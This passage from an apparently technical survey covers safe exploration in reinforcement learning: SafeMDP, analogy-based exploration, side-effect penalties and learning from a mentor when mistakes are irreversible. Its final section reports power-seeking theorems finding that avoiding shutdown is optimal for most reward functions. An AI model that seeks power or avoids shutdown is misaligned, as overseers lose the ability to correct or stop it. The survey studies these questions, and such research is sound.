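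These results show that an explorer designed for communicating environments can fail even at exploration, because getting stuck ends its search. They don't show that caution always improves exploration, since the rover learned most at the lowest safety level in the table.

### Building a region that is safe to explore

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) treats whether a state is dangerous separately from whether the agent can get back from it. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, is given the state that each action leads to, but not each state's *safety feature*, a number that must stay above a threshold h. For a rover, this number could depend on how steep the ground is. The agent can measure the feature only in the states it visits, and the measurements are noisy.

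SafeMDP starts from a small set of states known to be safe and expands it. A new state must pass three tests:

- **Safe.** The safety feature changes by at most L per unit of distance. If its value at a nearby state is certainly high enough, it must still be above h at the new state.
- **Reachable.** The agent can get to the new state in one step from the current set.
- **Returnable.** From the new state, the agent can get back to the current set by a path of any length through states that pass the safety test.

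For example, if the feature is at least 0.5 above the threshold at one square and changes by at most 0.1 per metre, every square within five metres is safe. A flat crater floor might pass this test, but it fails the returnability test if the only way out is too steep.

The algorithm models the safety feature with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts values at unvisited points and gives a margin of error for each. In each round, the agent takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain state that might help expand the safe set, and takes a measurement there.

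Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state, and that after a finite number of measurements it has found the whole safely reachable region, up to a chosen tolerance. As a lemma, they prove that the agent can always travel between any two states in its current set without leaving the states it has classified as safe. SafeMDP therefore still needs connectivity, but only within a region that the agent builds. The starting set must also be connected. A single safe state where the agent can stay is enough, although the agent can expand the set only if neighbouring states pass the tests.

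This guarantee covers a whole run, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's δ applies to each plan separately. If the rover ran the full 2% risk of each plan before the next plan replaced it, it would more likely than not be lost after 35 plans.

If L, the assumed limit on how fast the feature can change, is too small, the agent may classify a cliff as safe. But if L is as large as 10 per metre, an agent with a margin of 0.5 can certify only the next five centimetres, so a rover that moves in one-metre steps can't leave its starting set.

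In a test on a 120 by 70 metre area of Martian terrain, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable region without an unsafe action. A version that checked steepness but not returnability soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked only returnability treated every slope as safe and attempted an unsafe one. Both checks were therefore necessary. But Turchetta and colleagues tuned the terrain model to get good results and used narrower margins of error than the theorem requires, so the experiment does not confirm the theorem's guarantee.

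Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause later made the method more efficient in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019). They let an ordinary learning algorithm propose where to go, and check the safety only of places that matter for its goal. They also point out that Moldovan and Abbeel give no guarantee about how much their agent will explore.

In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process with a simpler weighted average of nearby measurements, so the time to add a measurement stays constant instead of growing with the cube of the number of measurements. On Martian terrain, their exploration phase took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for a method based on Gaussian processes. They prove safety for the whole run and near-optimal rewards within the safe region. But the reward guarantee is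 loose. With the settings of their experiments, it allows a loss equivalent to more than 0.16 of reward per step. Like SafeMDP, their method assumes that the agent knows where every action leads.

### Learning about dangerous actions from similar ones

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) drops that assumption. The agent does not know where its actions lead, and the outcomes may be random. The paper's example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), receives a list of analogies, each with a limit on how much the effects of two actions can differ. If a step on the practice rope has the same effect as a step on the high rope, the agent can learn about the high rope without going near it.

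The agent also knows the reward function, in which a negative reward marks an immediately dangerous action. It must learn which harmless-looking actions lead to danger later, as when a tightrope walker who has lost balance is still on the rope but about to fall. It starts with a set of safe actions within which it can travel freely, and adds a new action only when it can establish a return path to that set with no dangerous steps.

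Because the outcomes are random, the agent must identify every state that an action could lead to. No number of trials can rule out an outcome whose probability could be arbitrarily small. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows a number τ such that every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ. If τ = 5%, a possible outcome has less than a 0.6% chance of never appearing in 100 trials. They also assume that, for every action on the return path, the agent can already safely try a similar enough action. The tightrope walker, for example, must be able to practise turning round as well as crossing.

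Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent takes no dangerous action in an infinitely long run. They also give a polynomial bound on the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy. But "safe" here excludes what they call safe islands, where the agent could stay forever without danger but has no safe way back. They are excluded because the agent might get stuck on one with poor rewards. As with δ-safety, the best place in the environment may be one that the agent isn't allowed to enter.

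In two simulated games, ASE reached no unsafe states. Roderick and colleagues gave the same analogies to three ordinary exploration methods, which reached between 83 and 5,016 unsafe states on average. Knowing which actions are similar therefore does not keep an agent safe unless it uses that knowledge to avoid danger.

### Learning unknown dynamics without resets

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, extend such guarantees to machines with continuous motion, such as drones and racing cars. The agent does not know exactly how the machine responds to its controls, and nobody resets it. They prove that, with high probability, the agent satisfies its safety constraints throughout a single run and reaches close-to-optimal performance in finite time. Roderick and colleagues had proved similar guarantees for finite MDPs.

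The agent keeps a set of all the models that fit its data, and it acts only on plans that satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe set under *every* model. Among these plans, it looks for one that would reach an informative state under *at least one* model. If the machine behaves as that model predicts, the agent reaches the informative state, and if not, the agent learns from the difference.

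The drone always has a plan that ends in the safe set, and it can replace this plan with another such plan before completing it, so it doesn't have to return after each experiment. This replaces the resets that many other methods need.

The guarantee covers only safe policies that the agent can reach by gradual changes from those it already knows to be safe. A car might be able to stop before a gap at low speed and jump it at high speed, but crash at every speed in between, so the agent would never discover the jump. Prajapat and colleagues restrict their analysis this way because finding policies like the jump could require unsafe experiments. They also show that the agent can learn the dynamics only up to a tolerance that depends on the noise.

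Other recent methods still rely on separate trials. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) requires each trajectory to end in a region from which a reset is possible. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the *expected* cost of each episode, so a limit of 1 would permit an episode with a 1% chance of a cost of 100.

| Method | What the agent must know beforehand | Must it see the state? | Guarantee |
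|---|---|---|---|
| δ-safe exploration (Moldovan and Abbeel) | An accurate belief about the environment, including how the effects of actions depend on visible features | Yes | Each plan leaves a chance of at least δ of getting home |
| SafeMDP (Turchetta and colleagues) | Where every action leads, some safe states, and how smoothly safety varies | Yes, but its safety measurements may be noisy | With high probability, no unsafe state in the whole run, and full exploration of the safely reachable region up to a tolerance |
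| ASE (Roderick and colleagues) | The rewards, a connected set of safe actions, analogies, and the smallest possible transition probability | Yes | With high probability, no dangerous action ever, and a limited number of steps that are much worse than the best safe policy |
| Control without resets (Prajapat and colleagues) | The safety constraints, a safe set to start from, and limits on the noise and on how irregular the dynamics are | Yes | With high probability, safety throughout one continuous run and close-to-optimal performance in finite time |

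Every method in the table requires the agent to observe its state, because the way back depends on where the agent is. A rover that mistakes a crater floor for the open plain would wrongly conclude that it can drive home. Each method also needs prior knowledge about places the agent hasn't visited, unless the agent can ask someone for help.

### Why reversibility is not safety

Whether a robot can return to an earlier state depends on what the state includes. If it includes only the robot's position, the robot can break every vase on its route and still return. If it includes everything in the room, breaking a vase makes return impossible, but so does any irreversible change that someone else makes.

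Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show how this can lead an agent to interfere with other people. In their sushi example, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent's only task is to reach a goal, and it can do so equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent that loses reward for irreversible changes from that state can gain by removing the dish.

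A strict rule against irreversible change also prevents useful work. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent following it couldn't make an omelette, even if people wanted one, because breaking eggs is irreversible. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can't restore the starting state, so the rule gives it no reason to avoid breaking 99 more.

Another approach uses a penalty instead of a strict rule. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β · d(s; s′). The constant β scales the penalty, and d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state s′. The result depends on the choice of baseline and measure.

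One possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In that state the person eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the rescue counts as a deviation. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

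To solve this, the method compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent then receives at most one penalty for the rescue, and putting the vase back doesn't cancel that penalty. To include delayed effects, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent places it on a belt, the method simulates what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both cases.

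For the measure, they propose *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can reach state x from state s, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (easiest). Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, so there are eight possible states. With all three intact, every state is reachable. Breaking one vase makes four of the eight unreachable, a loss of 1/2. Breaking two gives a loss of 3/4, and breaking all three gives 7/8. A measure based only on whether the agent can restore the original room would give a loss of 1 in each case.

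Relative reachability therefore distinguishes small damage from large damage, but the distinction weakens as the damage grows. In this example, each further broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. In a room with 100 vases, the first ten account for 99.9% of the total penalty, so breaking the other 90 would add almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help.

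They tested combinations of baselines and measures in small grid worlds. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability made the agent take the sushi off the belt. A simpler measure, whether the agent could restore the starting state, did not, but only because the agent could never restore that state whatever it did, so the penalty was constant. The simpler measure failed another test, in which the agent pushed a box into a corner and could never get it out. Relative reachability with the step-by-step baseline avoided interference, offsetting and pushing the box into the corner. So did a related measure called attainable utility, which compares how much reward the agent could collect under a range of reward functions.

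The experiments made the problem easier than it would be in practice. The agent had a perfect simulator for predicting what would happen if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the penalty size that produced the best behaviour as scored by the designers' true preferences, and designers may have no such score outside a test. Computing the exact measure requires finding the reachability between all pairs of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than these grids.

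Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for judging safety. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash at almost any moment. The agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it too. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline in which the car follows the road, but acknowledge that this is hard to define without reference to the particular task.

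## Learning from a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

SafeMDP and ASE need knowledge about unvisited states beforehand, but a mentor can supply it while the agent works. An agent that doesn't know whether pulling a lever leads to a trap can ask the mentor instead of trying it. If the mentor has to answer at every step, however, the agent saves the mentor little or no work. The aim is therefore an agent that does nearly as well as its mentor while asking on a shrinking share of steps, so that both its regret and its number of queries are o(T), where T is the number of steps.

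Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent can learn from a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone, in multichain MDPs with infinitely many states and no resets. Infinite state spaces matter because an agent in the real world almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so it can't ask the mentor once in every state. The proof builds on an earlier model in which the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe.

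### Catastrophe as a product of risks

That model comes from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024). At each step, the agent sees a situation and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is therefore the product of its payoffs. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

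When payoffs are summed, an agent can meet the usual standard for learning and still be unlikely to avoid catastrophe. Suppose the mentor's payoff is always 1 and the agent's is always 1 − 1/T. The agent meets the standard because its average loss per step is 1/T, which shrinks to zero as T grows. Yet over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret to go to zero as T grows. This is possible because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful from the start when the run is longer.

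The agent never observes its payoffs, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. This assumption matches practice, where people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

### Why permission to ask is not enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove that for any algorithm whose number of queries is o(T), the worst-case regret goes to 1, the highest possible value. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

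In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The proof splits the interval into many equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other is slightly risky. The risk is greatest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges, so the safe action can switch from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk. An answer about one section therefore gives no information about its neighbours.

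Suppose the agent can ask its mentor for help 10,000 times in 100 million steps, and there are a million sections. The agent never asks in at least 99% of the sections, so it guesses there and is wrong about half the time. If the risk changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a wrong guess has an average risk of 1 in 4 million. But the agent makes nearly 50 million wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 240,000.

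The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. With as many sections as steps, the risks would be so small that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of survival. The result holds even if the agent knows how fast the risk can change and knows all the situations in advance.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The construction works because the safe actions can form any pattern at all across the million sections. Plaut and colleagues reverse the result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. Either of two conditions is enough:

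- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension* d. A learner that hears the right answer after every step can then make at most d mistakes, whatever order the situations come in.
- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations in which its policies can produce every possible combination of two actions. The situations must also be *smooth*, meaning that no set of them is more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed distribution, such as the uniform one.

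Suppose the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some distance that the agent doesn't know. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in it brakes at 20 metres but not at 10. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always place the next obstacle between the farthest distance at which the mentor is known to brake and the nearest at which they are known not to, so the learner can be wrong every time. Smoothness prevents this by limiting how precisely the adversary can choose the distance.

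In the negative result, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit. Under either condition, the total regret and the share of steps with a query both go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. If situations are one-dimensional, the regret falls like T^(−1/3) and the number of queries grows like T^(5/6). Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra risk is about 1% and the number of queries is about 100,000.

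### Local generalization

A learnable class is still not sufficient. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent could not afford a single mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can achieve this in general with few queries. Both papers therefore assume *local generalization*, which says that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar state:

|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

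Here a state s is a list of n numbers, πᵐ(s) is the mentor's action in s, μ is the payoff, and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between s and s′. Both payoffs are for acting in the current state s, one with the mentor's action there and the other with the action the mentor would take in s′. An agent that copies what the mentor did in a state 0.01 away therefore adds at most 0.01L to the risk.

This condition limits how sharply the right action can change. If the mentor brakes in one state and drives on in a state very close to it, braking and driving on must be about equally safe in both. The condition fails for medical records in which a single digit marks a fatal allergy, unless the encoding puts records that differ in that digit far apart. Plaut and colleagues give a similar example with spots on an X-ray. If cancer risk jumps at 3 mm, a good encoding has to put spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart.

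In an MDP, the assumption applies to where actions lead:

‖P(s, πᵐ(s)) − P(s, πᵐ(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖,

where P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next state. The left side is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two actions give to any set of next states.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 paper ended with an open question. Could an agent also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions, with only one attempt and few queries? The 2025 paper answers yes, with an agent that does the following at each step:

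1. A default learner proposes an action based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar states in which it has asked for help. It checks whether any of them lies within a distance ε of the current state and had this same action as the mentor's answer.
3. If it finds one, it takes the proposed action. If not, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and stores the state with the answer.

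The agent also asks at random, with probability k/T per step, to train the default learner.

Suppose T is 100 million, states are one-dimensional with values between 0 and 1, L = 1, and the mentor's policy comes from a class with a Littlestone dimension of 3. The settings that Plaut and colleagues recommend are then k = 1 million and ε = 0.0001. Their proof consists of three *reductions*, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one:

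1. *From constant feedback to occasional feedback.* The default learner would make at most 3 mistakes if it heard every answer. It hears only a random 1% of them, and it makes at most 3 mistakes on those steps. They are a fair sample, so it makes at most 300 mistakes overall in expectation.
2. *From few mistakes to little risk.* Whenever the agent acts on a mistaken proposal, the mentor took that same action in a state at most 0.0001 away, so the mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk. The total added risk is at most 300 × 0.0001 = 0.03. Checking for familiarity doesn't require many extra queries, because only about 10,000 states more than 0.0001 apart fit between 0 and 1 for each action.
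3. *From little risk to high reward.* The agent's regret in the MDP is at most T times the total added risk, plus the number of mistakes. This comes to about 3 million, or 3% of the most that any agent could earn.

The default learner must be very accurate because the last step multiplies the added risk by T. Standard learners, whose regret grows like √T, are not accurate enough. The better bound depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the class contains the mentor's exact policy.

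### Splitting regret into states and actions

The reduction from risk to reward does not change the algorithm. It splits the regret into two parts by adding and subtracting the reward that the mentor would earn in the agent's states:

regret = E[Σ r(sᵐ, πᵐ(sᵐ)) − Σ r(s, πᵐ(s))] + E[Σ r(s, πᵐ(s)) − Σ r(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s and a are the agent's state and action at each step, and sᵐ is the state the mentor would have reached by that step from the same starting state. The first part is the *state-based regret*, the loss from being in worse states than the mentor. The second is the *action-based regret*, the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the agent's states.

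If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent goes to hell, nearly all the regret is state-based. All actions in hell are equally bad, so the agent adds no action-based regret after arriving there. Definitions of regret that disregard earlier errors count only the action-based part.

In the example, the expected action-based regret is at most 300, because the agent departs from the mentor's choice at most 300 times in expectation and each departure loses at most 1 in reward.

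The proof for the state-based regret uses Δ, the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the probability that the agent is in the set at step t and the probability that the mentor would be. Δ starts at zero and grows only when the agent's action leads somewhere different from where the mentor's action would have led. The proof counts this growth as added risk of "catastrophe" by defining the payoff as the probability that the next state lies in a chosen set.

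The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them. The payoff can therefore be chosen freely in the proof, and the guarantee from the second reduction holds simultaneously for every payoff function with local generalization. In the example, Δ therefore never exceeds 0.03, which means the agent's states are worth at most 0.03 less per step than the mentor's, or 3 million less over the whole run.

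Other regret proofs need recoverability to limit the loss from an unexpected transition. The proof for UCRL2 bounds this loss by the time the agent needs to travel back. Plaut and colleagues instead allow for the agent to lose the full reward of 1 at every later step after any departure from the mentor's path, and make such departures so improbable that the expected loss is still small. Their proof therefore holds whether or not the agent can return.

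### The cost of dimension

The bounds on regret and queries both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions of a state. The exponent is 3/4 for n = 1 and 21/22, or about 0.955, for n = 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of steps on which the agent asks is then:

| Dimensions | Exponent | Share of steps with a query, T = 1 million | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
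|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 0.875 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 0.955 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A machine taking a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have taken fewer than 10²⁷ steps by now. For ten dimensions, the theorem therefore shows that the agent can become self-sufficient in principle, but not that it can do so within any period that matters to its users. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, although a good encoding may need fewer.

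This exponent probably comes from the size of the state space rather than from irreversibility. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 regret bound for infinite-state MDPs has the same exponent, even though it applies to settings where every error is recoverable. Covering a ten-dimensional space takes an enormous number of examples. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking questions.

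The algorithm is also impractical to run. For a policy class with finite VC dimension d, it keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the class, which can contain up to (41T)^d policies. With T = 1 million and d = 3, that limit is about 7 × 10²².

### An advisor who is safe but rarely right

Vanessa Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* (2019) covers fewer environments than the 2025 theorem but guarantees more reward. The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and may contain traps. The mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, must never take an action that reduces the value obtainable in the long run, and must take the best action with at least some fixed probability. The agent then comes close to the best possible reward, even if the advisor usually earns much less.

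Cohen and colleagues' agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the advisor take that action there. Given the assumption about the advisor, none of these actions leads to a trap, so the agent can safely compare them by trial and error without assuming that the environment is recoverable. If the advisor takes the best action 5% of the time, the chance that the agent still hasn't seen it after delegating 90 times in the same state is below 1%.

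Plaut and colleagues object that with finitely many states, the agent can eventually ask about every state, and that the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. The agent also has to update a Bayesian belief over environments, which Kosoy makes feasible by assuming a finite number of candidates. Another approach, published by Maillard and co-authors in 2019, lets the agent request whole trial runs from its current state. Plaut and colleagues note that the agent's regret and the number of trial runs can both grow linearly in the worst case, because they depend on how bad an irreversible action can be.

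The condition that the advisor never loses long-run value becomes too strict when delay is dangerous. Suppose a disaster has a small chance of striking at every step until someone prevents it. Every wasted step then reduces long-run value, so to meet the condition the advisor would have to prevent the disaster as well as anyone could, and the agent would add nothing.

Kosoy has worked out a version for this case that separates dangerous states, where a disaster is pending, from safe ones, where someone has already prevented it. The advisor must still avoid long-run losses in safe states, but may lose a little at every step in dangerous states.

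In Kosoy's example, the danger ends when someone enters the right code of n binary digits, and each step before that carries a 1/n⁵ risk of disaster. The advisor can recognize the right code but can only search for it at random. With n = 40, the search takes on the order of a trillion steps, while disaster occurs after about 100 million on average. The agent has a short list of candidate codes. It can enter one and leave the last step to the advisor, who almost never confirms a wrong code. Kosoy compares the code to a plan that the advisor can approve or reject.

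As n grows, the advisor's chance of disaster when working alone goes to 1, while the agent's goes to zero. So an agent can prevent a disaster that its advisor could not, without the advisor knowing the solution in advance. But the bound on the agent's risk is a constant times n^(−1/4), which falls only to 10% at n = 10,000 if the constant is 1. The advisor must also be able to judge a finished plan, because the method fails if a plan looks good but leads to disaster.

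### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee as an alternative to the asymptotically optimal agents that end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee works in any computable environment, including those with traps and hidden states. It has beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy, and normally takes the action with the highest expected reward under those beliefs. It explores only by letting the mentor act.

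The probability of deferring to the mentor depends on how much the agent expects to learn:

β = Σ over m of Σ over k < m of 1/(m²(m+1)) · min(1, (η/m) · V(m, k)).

Here V(m, k) is the information that the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from watching the mentor for m steps, and η is a constant. The weights add up to 1. Including recent expectations keeps the probability from dropping halfway through a useful demonstration, so the mentor has some chance of finishing it.

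Cohen and colleagues prove two results for agents with a bounded horizon. With probability 1, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, apart from a gap that shrinks to zero. The proof resembles the one for Inq:

1. As with Inq, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so the expected gain from watching the mentor goes to zero, and with it the probability of deferring.
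2. Once there is nothing left to learn from the mentor's behaviour, the agent correctly predicts how much reward the mentor's policy would earn. It also learns to predict the results of its own policy, because it keeps observing them.
3. The agent always follows the policy with the highest predicted value. If the mentor's policy were better by some fixed amount infinitely often, at least one of the two predictions would have to be wrong infinitely often, which contradicts step 2.

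Both values are calculated from Mentee's current position, so the theorem, like asymptotic optimality, holds even if Mentee is already in a trap. This makes the guarantee weaker than the one from 2025. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. Mentee may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalizes badly from what it has seen.

The experiments with Mentee used a 10 × 10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps, while the other learning agents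 explored until they fell into traps.

The experiment shows that a mentor with no skill except avoiding traps can be very useful. But the mentor knew the traps perfectly, and the comparison didn't include a purely Bayes-optimal agent, which might also have stayed away from unfamiliar squares.

Mentee's design also leaves some of the mentor's knowledge unused. It updates its beliefs about the environment only on observations and rewards, and keeps them independent of its beliefs about the mentor. If the mentor always turns away from a certain square, Mentee learns to predict this, but it doesn't raise its estimate that the square is a trap. In the experiment, its prior gave each unseen square a 25% chance of being a trap, which was enough to make entering one not worth the risk. With a more optimistic prior, it could have entered a square that the mentor was deliberately avoiding.

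A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is the better solution if the mentor can recognize risks as they arise, since it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But in a complex environment, people may never take some very dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and they might not recognize the danger if the agent proposed it. An agent that leaves exploration to its mentor is less likely to try such a sequence.

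### What the guarantees require

| Design | Environment | Condition on the mentor | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding catastrophe (Plaut and colleagues, 2024) | Any sequence of visible situations with local generalization | Policy from a known, learnable class | Chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's |
| Reward without resets (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) | Multichain MDP with visible states and local generalization | Policy from a known, learnable class | Average reward from the start approaches the mentor's |
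| Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | Finite MDP with visible states | Only safe actions, and sometimes the best one | Average reward from the start approaches the best possible |
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Any computable environment | Policy from a known, countable class | Eventually at least as good as the mentor from its current position |

Matching a mentor is useful only if the mentor is safe. A mentor with a 99.999% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding it for a million steps, so an agent that fails every time has almost no regret relative to that mentor. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

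The agent must also see what the mentor sees. Suppose a human driver notices ice that the car's camera cannot detect. The icy road looks the same to the agent as a dry one, so the measured distance between them is zero. If the agent has already asked about dry roads, it treats the icy one as familiar and drives on at full speed without asking. Plaut and colleagues list the assumption of full observability as a limitation of their result. Mentee can handle hidden states, but it still models the mentor as a policy that depends only on the history Mentee has seen.

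Even with visible states, the agent must reliably tell when a state is unfamiliar. It doesn't have to know L or construct the encoding itself, but it must correctly measure the distance to the nearest stored state. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem in machine learning. If the agent overestimates the distance, it only asks an unnecessary question, but if it underestimates the distance, it acts alone in a state where the mentor's earlier advice may be fatal, and the limit on the loss from a mistake no longer holds.

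The 2025 agent also has no way to improve on its mentor deliberately, because it doesn't use rewards. If the mentor earns 0.6 per step and the best policy earns 0.9, the theorem allows a loss of 0.3 per step forever. Delegative reinforcement learning would eventually close this gap, but only if the advisor sometimes takes the best action and never makes a fatal mistake. Mentee may do better than its mentor, as it did on the grid, but its theorem doesn't guarantee this.

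When no mentor is available, an agent might learn caution from mistakes that are bad but not fatal. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their model can't represent this, because the agent learns only from the mentor.

Kosoy has suggested starting with actions known to be safe and using what they reveal to identify further safe actions, much as SafeMDP expands its safe region. She proposes that an agent should be optimistic about uncertainty that is easy to resolve and pessimistic about uncertainty that is hard to resolve. It would then try an unfamiliar door that it can walk back through, but not an unfamiliar lever that might lead to a trap. Some environments don't provide enough safe evidence for this to work. Checking whether an agent can learn an arbitrary set of possible environments with traps is NP-hard,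 but Kosoy argues that one can efficiently check whether this procedure will find enough safe actions.

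## Power-seeking theorems and their dependence on irreversible choices

Irreversible choices also matter to an agent that knows its environment perfectly and makes no mistakes. If one action permanently closes off most of what the agent could do later, most of the goals it might have give it a reason to avoid that action. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) develops this idea into theorems about finite MDPs, and concludes that in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

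Some researchers argued that highly intelligent agents would seek power whatever their goals, and others replied that this argument projects human instincts onto machines. The power-seeking theorems address this dispute by deriving the tendency from the structure of the environment, without assuming anything about instincts.

### How POWER measures an agent's options

*POWER* measures how well an optimal agent could do from a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

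POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s, γ) is the best discounted value obtainable from state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum of later rewards into an average per step.

Suppose an agent starts in a hall with three exits. One leads to a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. The left exit leads to two rooms, but the agent can stay in only one of them and has to leave the other at the next step. The right exit leads to two rooms, and the agent can stay in either. Nobody can return to the hall. If the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the POWER of each place is:

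| Where the agent is | POWER | Value as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Left-hand room where it can stay | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.58 |
| Either right-hand room | 2/3 | 0.67 |

In the terminal state, the agent receives the same reward at every later step, and that reward is 1/2 on average. From a right-hand room, the agent can spend all later steps in the better of the two rooms, and the larger of two such random rewards is 2/3 on average. With 99 rooms to choose from, the average would be 0.99.

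These values depend on the distribution of rewards. If the only possible reward function gives 1 in the terminal state and 0 elsewhere, the terminal state has the highest POWER. A general claim about power-seeking therefore needs a way to compare reward functions without choosing a particular distribution.

### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by counting. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of reward functions made by rearranging its values among the states in every possible way. For example, if a function gives 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, its orbit has one member for each state. An inequality holds for *most* reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it strictly as satisfy its strict reverse. The definition extends to distributions over reward functions.

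This definition of "most" is weaker than the everyday one because it allows an even split and ignores ties. Turner and colleagues get a stronger result by adding conditions under which the reverse inequality does not also hold for most reward functions.

The proofs use a swap of states that turns every reward function favouring one action into one favouring the other. Suppose the reward is 1 in both left-hand rooms and 0 everywhere else, so the agent should go left. If we swap each left-hand room's reward with that of a right-hand room, the agent should go right. This works for every reward function that favours left, because the right-hand side contains a copy of everything the agent can do on the left. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so in each orbit at least as many favour right as left.

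The same swap does not always work in the other direction. Suppose the reward is 1 in one right-hand room, 0.6 in the left-hand room where the agent can stay, and 0 elsewhere. The agent should go right. After the swap, the 1 is in the left-hand room that the agent has to keep leaving, so going left earns only 0.5 per step in the long run. Going right is still better because it earns 0.6.

### Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown

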